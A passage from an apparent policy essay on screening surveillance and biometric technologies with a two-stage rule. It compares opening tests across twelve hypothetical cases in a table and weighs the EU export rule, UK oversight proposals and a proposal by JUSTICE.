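A two-stage rule uses a quick test to decide which cases need a closer look, and considers the operator and the checks only in those cases. The EU's export rule for unlisted surveillance products is somewhat similar. It depends first on whether a product was specially designed for covert surveillance, and then on whether the buyer may intend it for repression.

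That rule's first test is too narrow. Police vans at a demonstration, with signs announcing their cameras, would probably fail it, so the question about repression would never come up. Since the rule catches only cases that pass both tests, the first test should be broad and the second precise.

| Opening test | Cases it sends for review (of 12) | Cases that should be marked among them (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
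| Labour replacement | 11 | 3 |
| Marginal benefit | 3 | 1 |
| Identification and linkage | 4 | 2 |
| Symmetry | 6, or 7 with the minority-language model | 3 |
| Marginal benefit or identification and linkage | 6 | 3 |

Labour replacement is a poor first test because it sends almost everything for review. The combination in the last row works much better. It clears six cases immediately and sends the other six for review: the national calls, the demonstration, the resident files, the missing child, distant gait identification and the hospital study. Reviewers would then apply the use-and-access criterion. They would clear the hospital study and the search for the child, flag the three surveillance cases, and postpone a decision on distant gait identification until it has an operator.

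Different bodies could apply the two parts of this opening test. A research funder would ask who gains from the next improvement, and a licensing or procurement office would ask whether a proposed system identifies people and links them to lasting records. The reviewer needs to be independent of the operator. In Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*, William Webster, Britain's biometrics commissioner, asks for an independent regulator to authorise high-risk uses in advance. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has proposed an oversight body that could pause deployments. A pause would help if a watchlist grew after the cameras were in place, but the first crowd would already have been scanned.

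In its response to the consultation, the British law-reform organisation JUSTICE instead proposes a law covering any tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, whatever the technology. This would exclude the newsroom and the hospital study without the need to review them. But it could also miss the speech model with no customers, which has no law-enforcement purpose yet, and the ministry's resident files, which the ministry could describe as a way to plan bus routes.

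The combined opening test looks good partly because it was chosen after the criteria had been tried on these twelve cases, and it would probably do worse on twelve new ones. It also clears the minority-language model immediately. If a ministry later used that model to monitor the community's calls, the rule could catch the assembled system only if someone outside the ministry knew the system existed and had the authority to review it.
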